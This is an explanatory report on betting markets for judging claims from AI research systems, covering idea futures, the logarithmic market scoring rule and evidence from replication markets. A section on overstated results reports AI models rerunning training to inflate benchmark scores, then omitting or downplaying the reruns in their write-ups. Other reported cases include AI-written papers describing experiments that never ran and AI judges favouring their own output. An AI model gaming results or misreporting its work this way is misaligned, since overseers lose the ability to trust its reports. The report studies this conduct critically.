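# Betting Markets for Judging the Claims of AI Research Systems

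## Why anyone would bet on the claims of AI research systems

An AI research system forms hypotheses, runs or analyses experiments and reports findings with little human direction. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so onlookers can read the price as the event's probability. Some researchers now propose markets in which people, programs or both would bet on whether an AI research system's claims hold up. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a claim could look up its price. Betting on science is a much older idea than these systems, but researchers are reviving it because AI systems now produce claims faster than people can check them.

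### Cheap claims and expensive checks

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at work. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8), rented processors and access to the open web. The agents read the literature, chose hypotheses, wrote and debugged code, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to automated reviewers and typeset their papers. Human help was limited to logistics, a software fix, a deadline extension and a request for more readable prose.

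AI systems can produce research more easily than people can check it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a project at the University of Zurich that generated 1,000 empirical economics papers between January and April 2026. The two economists could not afford the skilled labour to review them all, so they did not know how good the papers were. At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue more generally that the cost of one more hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of a physical test stays roughly the same. Software can predict millions of crystal structures, but confirming one takes heavy computation and then synthesis in a laboratory. Nor can software shorten the growing seasons needed to test a drought-resistant crop in several climates.

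Claims are much easier to test in some fields than in others. Programs such as Lean, which mechanically verify each step of a proof, make AI-written mathematics easy to test, so nobody needs betting odds on a theorem that Lean has accepted.

Automated checking of empirical papers has improved fast, which is probably the best reason to doubt that anyone needs a market. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how many planted errors AI checkers caught. In July 2026 the best checker caught 99% of errors planted one to a paper, up from around 30% for the first "reasoning" models eighteen months earlier. But checkers catch a smaller share when a paper contains several errors, and their confidence scores are too unreliable to use for deciding when a human can skip the review. A paper can also be free of detectable errors and still report an effect that vanishes in new data. So there is still no trustworthy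 estimate of the chance that a claim will hold, and advocates of betting want the market to provide one.

### How the systems overstate their results

The gap would matter less if the systems reported their own results without exaggeration. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to devise a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. When progress stalled, both models repeated their training with almost nothing changed, which could make a worthless method look good by luck. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its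 reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of a model in training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its own reruns out.

The models also wrote at length about mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye do not go as far as calling these descriptions untrue, so a contract on whether each sentence is literally accurate might well pay out, even though a contract on whether the improvement reappears in a fresh run would not.

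Kirgis and colleagues found a different kind of overstatement. The researchers who wrote the two original papers graded the agents' attempts as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Yet the logs contained no hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents had dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative ones. The sample is small, with only two papers and two reviewers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had done the work. Still, it shows that a system can overclaim without concealing anything, by drawing a sweeping conclusion from weak tests.

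The widest survey so far is a benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI agents to write follow-ups to recent scientific papers and marked the results against criteria that scientists had verified. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents attempted fifteen tasks each, and that 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed the research-integrity stage, which tests, for example, whether reported values trace back to recorded outputs. None passed all three stages. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), some papers described experiments that never took place, and 58 of 64 self-assessments were too lenient.

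A paper fails if it misses a single criterion, so the 114 failures need not be frauds. The judge was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the most successful agent, with 11 of the 21 passes, so it may have favoured its own papers. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on newer models, and AI judges' preference for their own output was one of only three effects that had grown stronger. But such favouritism would raise the number of passes, so it cannot explain why so few papers passed.

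### Hanson's idea futures

The economist Robin Hanson made much the same complaint about human scientists in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), arguing that academics earn their rewards "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". He called peer review a popularity contest in which reviewers take no personal risk and insiders praise insiders. He also argued that a scientist who failed to get tenure gains little from being able to say "I told you so" later. Some evidence supports part of this, though it is evidence of noise more than of favouritism. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, put the same papers before two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

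Hanson's remedy was to let people bet on disputed claims, in a market he named "idea futures". In his weather example, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank takes no risk. A buyer keeps the coupon she believes in and sells the other. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. Someone who thinks the true chance is 50% expects to gain $1.80 on every coupon bought at that price, and her buying pushes the price up towards her estimate. For a scientific question, the traders need a carefully worded claim and a judging organisation that agrees to give a verdict if it has to.

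Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His contemporaries thought it impossible, and he died an intellectual outcast in 1930, about three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. Hanson imagined Wegener opening a market and offering a token bet at odds of one to four, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance that the theory would be vindicated. Ridicule would not have lowered that figure, so his opponents would have had to bet money against the theory or let it stand.

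Hanson hoped that journalists and policymakers would treat the price as the current state of expert opinion, and that it would also steer research money. A foundation could subsidise a market on, say, the mass of the neutrino (a very light particle) without choosing who should measure it or how. In his example, a laboratory spends $300,000 on the measurement, quietly buys bets in line with its result before publishing, and sells them for a gain of $400,000 once it has persuaded the other traders.

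### Could the market do harm?

In *Prediction Markets for Science* (2017), the philosopher Michael Thicke objected that such markets may do science more harm than good. One possible harm is that, if readers defer to market prices, a field could end up with a visible consensus but less of the argument that should support it. Scientists settle disputes by giving reasons that other people can test and build on. A price doesn't include those reasons, and a trader who can profit from a reason has a motive to keep it private, at least for a while.

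Hanson answered more than thirty objections in 1990, including versions of this one. He replied to the worry about secrecy that a trader whose evidence clearly favours one side does best to buy, publish, wait for the price to move and then sell, so the market pays for disclosure. He conceded that traders may prefer to keep a finding secret when its implications are unclear. He replied to the worry about herds that every trade is a bet that the consensus is wrong, and that anyone who spots a thoughtless consensus can make money by correcting it. Rich traders would have influence only by risking their money, and careless ones would lose it. He was more concerned about questions that take a long time to settle. Bettors could sell early, just as people buy forty-year bonds without expecting to hold them to the end. But over several decades the reward for correcting a wrong price becomes small,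 and someone might keep a price wrong until the other traders gave up.

His most general reply is that any system of incentives needs some arbiter of quality, and a question that is hard to settle for a bet is hard for peer review too. This seems right about settlement, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about reasons, because referees at least have to write their reasons down.

Hanson's reply about insider trading fits AI research systems badly. He thought it a minor problem in science because "nature has no insiders or employees", but whoever holds an AI system's transcripts is an insider in a bet on its paper. Sol's transcripts recorded its reruns, so anyone who held them could have bet against the result with far more confidence than a reader who had only the write-up.

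### The scientific idea market

Tomašev and colleagues cite Hanson and adapt his plan to research in which machines supply the ideas and do much of the trading. Their "scientific idea market" has four stages:

1. *Anchoring.* The system registers its idea. It computes a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint, from its prompt, its context and its experimental plan, and posts the hash to a ledger that nobody can alter. This establishes where the idea came from before anyone evaluates it.
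2. *Ex-ante evaluation.* Independent AI critics stake computing credits or tokens on whether the proposal is theoretically sound and physically workable. This is a synthetic market, one in which every trader is a program, and it puts a price on the idea before any experiment.
3. *Brokerage and trade.* The owner turns the idea into a digital token that carries legal rights and licenses shares of it to laboratories that can run the experiment.
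4. *Validation payout.* When a physical test succeeds, software automatically releases royalties to the originator of the idea.

Hanson's examples mostly concern theories and results already in dispute. Here the critics bet on untried proposals to help decide which deserve laboratory time. Tomašev and colleagues make their case conditional on the markets proving reliable, and they list obstacles, including swarms of agents trading under false identities. They also discuss the "oracle problem". Payment software has no direct access to a laboratory, so somebody must report whether the experiment worked, and that report may be mistaken or fraudulent. They suggest using instruments that cryptographically sign their raw measurements. A signature can establish which machine produced a number, but someone still has to judge whether the number supports the hypothesis.

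People would want this market because laboratory time is scarce, but that scarcity also means most proposals will never reach the fourth stage. Critics who staked credits on those proposals need another way to learn whether they won.

### Reading and scoring a price

To judge a market's prices, it helps to know the base rate, which is the share of similar claims that hold. This rate depends heavily on what counts as holding. Of the 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested, 22 had expired (a fifth or less of the original effect remained), 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had strengthened. The base rate is 22% if only the findings that persisted or strengthened count, and 56% if the weakened ones count too. The expired findings were not necessarily wrong when first reported, because in many cases newer models had stopped making the mistakes in question.

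A market is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it prices at 70% hold. It discriminates well if it gives higher prices to claims that hold than to claims that fail. A market can do either without the other. Of those 50 findings, 22% held on the stricter count, so a market that priced all of them at 22% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify which ones would hold. If five of ten claims hold, a market that prices those five at 60% and the other five at 40% discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because every claim at 60% held and every claim at 40% failed.

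Testing whether a reviewer can tell good claims from bad ones requires examples of both. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had an automated self-reviewer that never accepted a draft, and human experts agreed with the rejections. But both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a claim that holds and 0 for one that fails, and lower is better. A price of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim holds and 0.64 if it fails. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Averaged over many claims, with claims at the same price grouped together, the score breaks down exactly:

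Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Here b is the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's price and the share of claims in that group that held, and discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and b. For the ten claims above, this gives 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.16. The last term is the score of a forecaster who always quotes the base rate. With a base rate of 22%, it is about 0.17, so a market that scores 0.17 on such claims beats the coin-flipper's 0.25 but does no better than always quoting the base rate.

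### Three uses of a price

How accurate a price needs to be depends on how people use it. Ranking claims to decide which to check requires the least accuracy. A funder who can afford to test five of the ten claims above only needs to know their order, so prices of 60% and 40% work as well as 99% and 1%.

To warn readers, the market needs calibration as well as discrimination. An engineer who sees 60% beside a claim and has to decide whether to build on it will assume the claim has a 60% chance of being sound. In the ten-claim market that would mislead her badly, since every claim at that price was sound.

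The third use is to reward or penalise the system that made the claim, which takes more than good calibration overall. Suppose a market prices 100 claims at 60%, 50 from each of two systems, and 40 of the first system's claims hold but only 20 of the second's. The prices are right on average, but a payment tied to them treats the two systems alike. The price must therefore be right for each system separately, and it must stay right once the systems have something to gain from moving it. Epoch AI's test is a discouraging precedent, because both models reran their training to inflate a benchmark score when nothing else was at stake.

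## From claim to contract to price

### Writing the contract

The claim "this method improves reasoning" is too vague to bet on, because two honest traders could watch the same experiment and disagree about who had won. Forecasts are often this vague. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no figure for how accurate a reliable forecast must be. The foundation warns that making such a statement precise can take a lot of skill and effort.

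A contract on a research claim must specify the population (which models, people or materials the claim covers), the test, the threshold for success, the deadline and the judge. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe how they did this in bulk for SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2019 to rate the credibility of 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. A separate team extracted the main claims. Traders then bet on whether a replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The replication would use much the same method but new data and probably a far larger sample. A typical "Yes" contract pays $1 if the replication succeeds.

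Liu and colleagues list three things that "reproducible" could mean in AI research: rerunning the paper's own code, trying the method on different data, or rebuilding the method independently and trying that version on different data. To see how much the choice matters, suppose an AI-written paper reports that a new training method raised a small language model's score on 1,000 school maths problems from 60% to 65%, and concludes that the method improves reasoning. Each contract below gives an independent laboratory six months to run the test and announce the verdict. The results are invented.

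| Contract | Population and test | Pays if | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The paper's code, model and 1,000 problems | The gain is at least 3 points | 4.6 points | Yes |
| Fresh problems, any gain | The same model on 40,000 new maths problems | The gain is statistically significant | 1 point | Yes |
| Fresh problems, large gain | The same model on the same 40,000 problems | The gain is at least 3 points | 1 point | No |
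| New models | Newly written code, three other models, logic puzzles as well as maths | At least two models gain 3 points | None does | No |

All four contracts are fair readings of the paper's sentence. The two on fresh problems use the same experiment. With 40,000 problems, a one-point gain is too large to be chance, but it is only a fifth of the gain the paper reported. Well-informed traders might price the rerun contract at 95% and the new-models contract at 5%, and a careless journalist could quote either as the odds that the method works. Because the wording of the contract can change the answer so much, the system that made the claim shouldn't write it.

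Selling a separate contract for each band of results avoids the argument over thresholds. The exchange Kalshi does this for the next day's high temperature, with contracts such as "82–83°F". In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) reads the prices together as a full probability distribution. Similar bands for the gain on fresh problems would let readers apply their own thresholds.

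The drawback is that a small group of traders has more prices to keep consistent. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes 39 people who traded on hypotheses from a DARPA social science programme. Each hypothesis had one contract on whether it would succeed and another on the size of its effect. For one hypothesis, the yes/no contract closed at 72%, which is hard to reconcile with the effect-size contract's close at 0.04 standard deviations, or almost no effect. The hypothesis succeeded, with an effect of 0.30 standard deviations.

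Some claims are very hard to turn into a contract. For example, one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents concluded that no signal from inside a model could work. The closest tradeable version is a bet that nobody will publish a working signal by a certain date, but that bet would pay out even if nobody looked for one.

Even careful wording can leave some cases unclear. *Mantic Monday* discusses a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power, which would count as happening if he were "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and gives the hypothetical example of him missing a key meeting because he is stuck in a lift. At Kalshi, a staff member rules on such cases. A research contract also needs a referee, for instance to decide whether a test still counts when the laboratory has to change a step in the method. It also needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test, the simplest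 being to return the stakes.

A contract pays on the result of a test, which can differ from the truth. Liu and colleagues call a single replication "only a proxy for truth" and note that readers can correct for this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a test passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If t is the chance that the claim is true, the price should be 0.90t + 0.05(1 − t). A price of 60% implies that t is about 65%. A claim that everyone knew to be true would trade at 90%.

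### How the price forms

On an ordinary exchange, a trader who wants to buy must find someone willing to sell. That works badly when only a handful of people care about a claim. Hanson's solution was the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automated trader that always quotes a price and has a fixed limit on its losses. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, trace the rule to papers he published in 2003 and 2007, and credit Yiling Chen and David Pennock with formalising the link between scoring rules of this kind and automated traders that sell contracts. The automated trader works from a cost function:

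C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

Here q₁ is the number of contracts sold so far that pay $1 if the first outcome happens, q₂ is the number for the second outcome, and so on. The operator chooses b, which controls how much money it takes to move the price. Anyone who buys contracts pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

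and the prices of all the outcomes always add up to 1.

For example, in a yes/no contract with b = 100, both quantities start at zero, both prices at 0.50, and C at 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A trader who thinks the claim is likely to hold buys 138.6 Yes contracts. Since e^1.386 is 4, the Yes price becomes 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80, and C becomes 100 ln 5, or 160.9. She pays the difference, $91.6, which averages 66 cents a contract because the price rose as she bought. She collects $138.6 if the claim holds, a profit of $47.0, and loses her $91.6 if it fails.

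The operator loses whatever the traders gain, which in this example is $47.0 if the claim holds. In general, a trader who moves the Yes price from p₀ to p makes b ln(p/p₀) if the claim holds and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it fails. When several people trade in turn, the intermediate prices cancel, so their total gain depends only on the first and last prices. If a second trader pushes the price back from 0.80 to 0.60 and the claim holds, that trader loses $28.8 and the operator's loss falls to $18.2, the same as if one person had moved the price straight from 0.50 to 0.60. The operator loses the most when the price ends at 0 or 1 and proves right. That loss is 100 ln 2 = $69.3, however many people trade.

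That figure assumes the market opens at 50%. An operator who knows that only 22% of similar claims hold might sensibly open at 22% instead, but the worst case is then that the claim holds, which would cost the operator up to 100 ln(1/0.22), or $151.

The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose a trader believes a Yes outcome has a 70% chance. Each Yes contract is worth 70 cents to her, so she should buy until the price reaches 0.70. She expects to make $8.2 if she stops there, compared with $6.1 if she stops at 0.60. If she exaggerates and pushes the price to 0.80, her expected profit falls to $5.4, and at 0.90 she expects to lose $7.1. The same holds for any belief, which makes the LMSR a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she actually believes.

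The argument assumes that she trades only once, cares about her average winnings and has no other stake in the price. A company betting on its own system's paper would not meet the last condition.

### Why an obscure claim needs a subsidy

An operator who runs an LMSR should expect to lose money, and the loss is the price of the information. Markets on elections and football do without this subsidy only because losing traders pay instead. Fees aside, traders in an unsubsidized market can win only what other traders lose. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders on the exchange Polymarket produce its accuracy, while the majority fund it.

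Hardly anyone will bet for fun on whether a training method works on 40,000 maths problems. Without casual bettors, someone who has studied the paper closely has nobody to win money from. Other traders who see an eager seller have good reason to suspect that the seller knows something and to stay away. So there may be no trades, even when several people have useful information.

Thin trading has made market prices unreliable before. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* describes how the exchange Intrade split the global temperature for 2012 into bands of 0.05°C and matched buyers directly with sellers. Some bands traded so little that their prices gave no reliable probability. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the big exchanges beat the poll-based models on the presidential race in every state it compared, but did worse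 on individual House races, where low volume left traders little to gain from being right. In the first round of SCORE's replication markets, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, an average of fewer than six per claim.

With so few trades, the operator's choice of b has a large effect on the price. If b is 10, a single $10 purchase moves the price from 50% to 82%, so the price reflects one person's opinion. If b is 100, the same purchase moves it only to 55%, and a trader with little money can't move it close to the probability she believes is right. The closing price may also depend on who happened to trade last. In similar markets, traders contributed most of the information soon after opening and prices then fluctuated, so *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* also tests a time-weighted average of the price over the second half of trading.

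The subsidy has to be large enough to pay for reading. Suppose someone studies a paper and correctly puts the claim's probability at 80%. With b = 100 and an opening price of 50%, she expects to make 0.8 × $47.0 − 0.2 × $91.6, or about $19. If the reading took three hours, she earns a little over $6 an hour and has to risk $91.6 to do so. Raising b to 1,000 would increase her expected profit to $193, but also multiply her stake and the operator's worst-case loss by ten. For the thousand economics papers from the Zurich project, with one contract each, that loss would rise from $69,300 to $693,000. These figures assume that every contract settles. If only a few do, the expected reward for reading shrinks in proportion.

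Some evidence suggests that money matters less than this implies. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) did not find that markets with more money in them were systematically more accurate. Popular questions may be harder, which could hide a benefit from the extra money, so the paper also looked at windfalls. Polymarket traders who win a bet spend much of the money on the kinds of market they already use. Because a narrow win is largely luck, these winnings add money to other markets more or less at random. The added money had no effect on prices in the short run.

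But Decker himself thinks that people who *expect* a bigger market probably invest in better forecasts, and an advance subsidy works by creating that expectation. His test also concerns markets that already have traders, and a market on an obscure research claim may have none.

### Forecasts without trading

The simplest alternative to a market is a survey in which each person privately gives a probability and the organiser averages the answers. Participants don't need to hold money or understand an exchange, and a useful average needs only a few independent answers per claim. SCORE used both methods, with one week of individual surveys before each two-week round of trading.

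The forecasts in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* cost $16 per claim in prizes. The organisers handed out claims in batches of ten and paid the four best forecasters in each batch $80, $40, $20 and $20. Most participants got nothing for their time. The organisers scored forecasters against one another's answers, so they could pay before any replication had finished.

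A simple average of forecasts gives a specialist and a guesser the same weight. In a market, people can choose the claims they understand and bet more when they are surer. This advantage may be small in practice. In *Predicting replicability*, markets predicted 73% of 103 replication results correctly and surveys predicted 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Organisers can also give more weight to people who have done well before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs trailed a team of professional human forecasters by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 programs trailed by 12.08. Weighting by past performance costs no more per claim than a survey, but it requires a history of settled questions for each forecaster, and such histories are scarce in research.

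A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% or 30% on every question has an average Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Individual scores vary so much by chance that it takes about 84 settled questions for this gap to reach twice its standard error. SCORE planned about 250 replications for its 3,000 papers, so a volunteer who forecast 84 papers could expect about seven of them to be checked. Forecasting records on other subjects would be easier to collect, but a good election forecaster may know nothing about training methods.

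The third alternative is structured group discussion, which the repliCATS project, based in Australia, used to rate claims for SCORE. Each member of a small group reads a claim and privately estimates the chance that it will replicate, with a lower and an upper bound. The members then see one another's figures and reasons, discuss them, and privately give revised estimates. They don't have to agree, and the project combines their revised estimates mathematically.

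Discussion lets one member point out a flaw that the others missed. Unlike a price, it also leaves a written record of reasons, which partly answers Thicke's objection that markets show a consensus without the argument behind it. But a confident speaker can lead everyone into the same mistake, whereas the errors of people who work alone tend to cancel out.

It also takes the most expert time. If five people each spend half an hour on a claim, that is two and a half hours of work, or $125 at $50 an hour, not counting the organiser's time to recruit the group and keep it moving. The thousand Zurich papers would take 2,500 hours. Paying traders properly to read carefully would cost a similar amount or more, so the saving comes from asking people for quick judgements, whichever method collects them.

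### How accurate prices are in general

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from a 2026 PNAS study (preprint title *The knowability of the future*) by Dickerson, Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University. They examined about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people submit probabilities instead of trading. The questions covered twelve subject areas and ran for anything from hours to years. Events given a probability of *p*% happened approximately *p*% of the time, according to the abstract quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

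NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, adds that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a question's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because, as information arrived, participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that would not. This is a problem for betting on research claims, because there may be no new information about a claim until somebody tests it.

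The averages also hide consistent errors. Forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Technology is probably the closest of these subjects to AI research, and a tendency to overrate new technology would be a serious flaw in a check on overstated papers. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and also found that calibration varied with the subject, as well as with the time left before a contract settled.

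An average over a million questions can hide large errors in a small group of them. If the pool had included 1,000 contracts on research claims, each priced 30 percentage points too high, they would have moved the overall average by 0.03 of a point, and nobody looking at the headline result would have noticed.

Calibration is also an easy test, since a market can pass it by always quoting the base rate. Decker therefore prefers Brier scores, and by that measure the markets he studied consistently beat every forecast he compared them with except sports betting odds. He could use only forecasts that somebody already publishes, such as a university's predictions of combat deaths. No comparable forecast exists for most claims in AI-written papers.

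Betting markets do best on questions that repeat. Crosier studied five years of Kalshi's temperature markets in seven American cities and found that, after the first hour of trading, their forecasts had about 10% less error than the best public forecast. Those traders start from excellent public weather models and learn every day whether they were right. Someone who bets on a new training method may wait months for the result, and her next bet will be on a different kind of claim.

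Expertise is harder to supply than money. Ahart (2026), in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, cites the finance researcher Richard Borghesi's view that markets are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. The implied chance later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded, while an infectious disease specialist called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low". Millions of people had heard about that ship, but perhaps only a few dozen could judge a typical claim about training methods, and some of them will work for the company making the claim.

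## What markets on scientific replications have shown

Since 2012, researchers have bet on whether one another's published findings would hold up when an independent team repeated the study. These markets are the best available test of whether market prices can distinguish sound research claims from unsound ones. The traders were mostly academics, and each contract named a specific test that somebody then ran. The findings came from psychology, economics and the other social sciences, and human researchers wrote all the papers.

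### The early markets

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) gave researchers $100 each to trade contracts on psychology findings that a large project was about to try to replicate. If a closing price of 50% or more counts as a forecast of success, the prices correctly predicted the outcome for 29 of the 41 findings with results. Traders in later markets received $50 each. By the same measure, prices in those markets were right about 11 of 18 economics experiments (Camerer and colleagues, 2016), 18 of 21 experiments from the journals *Science* and *Nature* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018), and 18 of 24 psychology findings (Forsell and colleagues, 2019).

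Results from samples this small can mislead. Dreber and colleagues ran their market in two batches. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack looked at the batches separately in *Prediction Markets of Replicability* and found the prices were right about nine times in ten in the first batch but only about half the time in the second.

Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled all four markets in *Predicting replicability*, which covers 103 findings. Of these, 49% replicated. Closing prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes. The traders had also filled in a survey before trading, and their average answers did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.56.

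Low prices predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted success. Of the 31 findings that closed below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, while only 47 of the 72 that closed at 50% or above replicated. The other 25 made up almost half of the 53 failures. The prices would therefore be more useful for choosing which papers to distrust than for choosing which to build on.

### The 2026 results

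*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers another 28 classic studies in social psychology and decision-making, half of them with more than 1,000 citations. Students at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications, and early-career researchers later rechecked about half of them. Each trader received $50 to bet with and could read the original paper and the replication plan. The first round, in December 2019, had 64 traders, and the second, in September 2020, had 50.

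Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated, while the average closing price was 70% and the average survey answer was 65%. Both methods were right about 18 findings. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for the market (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 for the survey (−0.12 to 0.58). The market's interval is so wide that its prices may have predicted outcomes better than those of the pooled early markets, or hardly at all. The market's correlation was 0.08 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, but with only 12 and 16 findings, that difference could easily be due to chance.

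The Brier scores were 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey. Always forecasting the base rate of 57% would have scored about 0.245, and always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. After two weeks of trading, the market was therefore slightly more accurate than a constant 50% forecast. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts can complement replications but are a poor substitute for them.

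The SCORE programme was far larger, with about 3,000 papers. Its human forecasts came from two projects, Replication Markets and repliCATS. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods, each "by best performing metric".

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts for 37 claims with independent replications that had large enough samples to be informative, so 76% means 28 right and 78% means 29. The announcement and the paper's abstract differ on which method was more accurate. The announcement gives 78% for Replication Markets, but the abstract gives 78% as the best figure for repliCATS and 76% as the best for Replication Markets.

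The best figures also overstate how well both methods could be expected to perform. There are many ways to combine a group's judgements into one score, and nobody can know which will do best until the replications are finished. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the project's data, lists 38 that repliCATS used. The median figures are fairer. Replication Markets had a median of 73%, with a range from 68% to 76%, and repliCATS had a median of 68%, with a range from 59% to 78%. These medians correspond to 27 and 25 correct answers out of 37. Even the 73% is imprecise, because a true accuracy anywhere between about 57% and 85% could plausibly produce that result.

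Mody and colleagues also report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, so they ranked the claims about equally well.

The organisers had hoped for a stronger test. In *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), they told prospective forecasters that an independent team would choose about 200 claims at random for replication. The pandemic disrupted this plan, and Gordon had to submit his doctoral thesis on the project, *Estimating credibility of science claims* (2021), without any results to check the forecasts against. SCORE eventually attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, and 49% of the papers replicated, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026).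 But the comparison with human forecasts covers only about one in 80 of the papers that people assessed.

### Does a market earn its cost?

A market has to beat a survey by enough to justify the extra money and effort, and the evidence that it does is weak. In the pooled data, the mean absolute error (the average gap between forecast and outcome) was 0.384 for market prices and 0.423 for survey answers, a statistically significant difference. But this measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes a finding has a 70% chance of replicating has an expected error of 0.42 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Market prices were more extreme than average survey answers, so they had an advantage on this measure whether or not they contained more information.

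Gordon and colleagues' other calculations support this suspicion. When they rounded each survey answer to yes or no and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39, almost the same as the market's. The Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration, and by that measure Chandrashekar and colleagues could not distinguish their market's accuracy from their survey's.

Nearly all of these comparisons are flawed because the same people completed the survey before trading. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that people who expect to bet on their answers soon may take more care over the survey. If so, a survey on its own would be less accurate than these results imply. They suggest randomising the order, which would be easy to do. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues note that the early surveys paid nothing for accuracy, so a survey with prizes might do better.

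The stakes cost between about $140 and $490 per finding in the early markets and about $200 in Chandrashekar and colleagues' market, not counting software and staff. At $200 each, markets on the thousand Zurich economics papers would cost about $200,000, compared with $16,000 for a survey with prizes like those in SCORE's COVID-19 project. On the present evidence, a funder should start with the survey, though smaller stakes might attract traders just as well.

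### A rule that uses only the p-value

The p-value already printed in most of the papers also helps predict replication, without the need for a market. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when it is below 0.05. In *Predicting replicability*, 74% of the findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher p-value.

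Schimmack turned this into a forecasting rule in *Predicting Replication Outcomes*. The rule, which anyone can apply in seconds, is to bet on a finding if its p-value is below 0.005 and against it otherwise. It correctly predicted 74 of the 103 outcomes, one fewer than the market. It identified 39 of the 53 failures, compared with the market's 28, but it was also wrong more often when it rejected a finding. Of the 54 findings it rejected, 15 replicated, compared with three of the 31 the market rejected.

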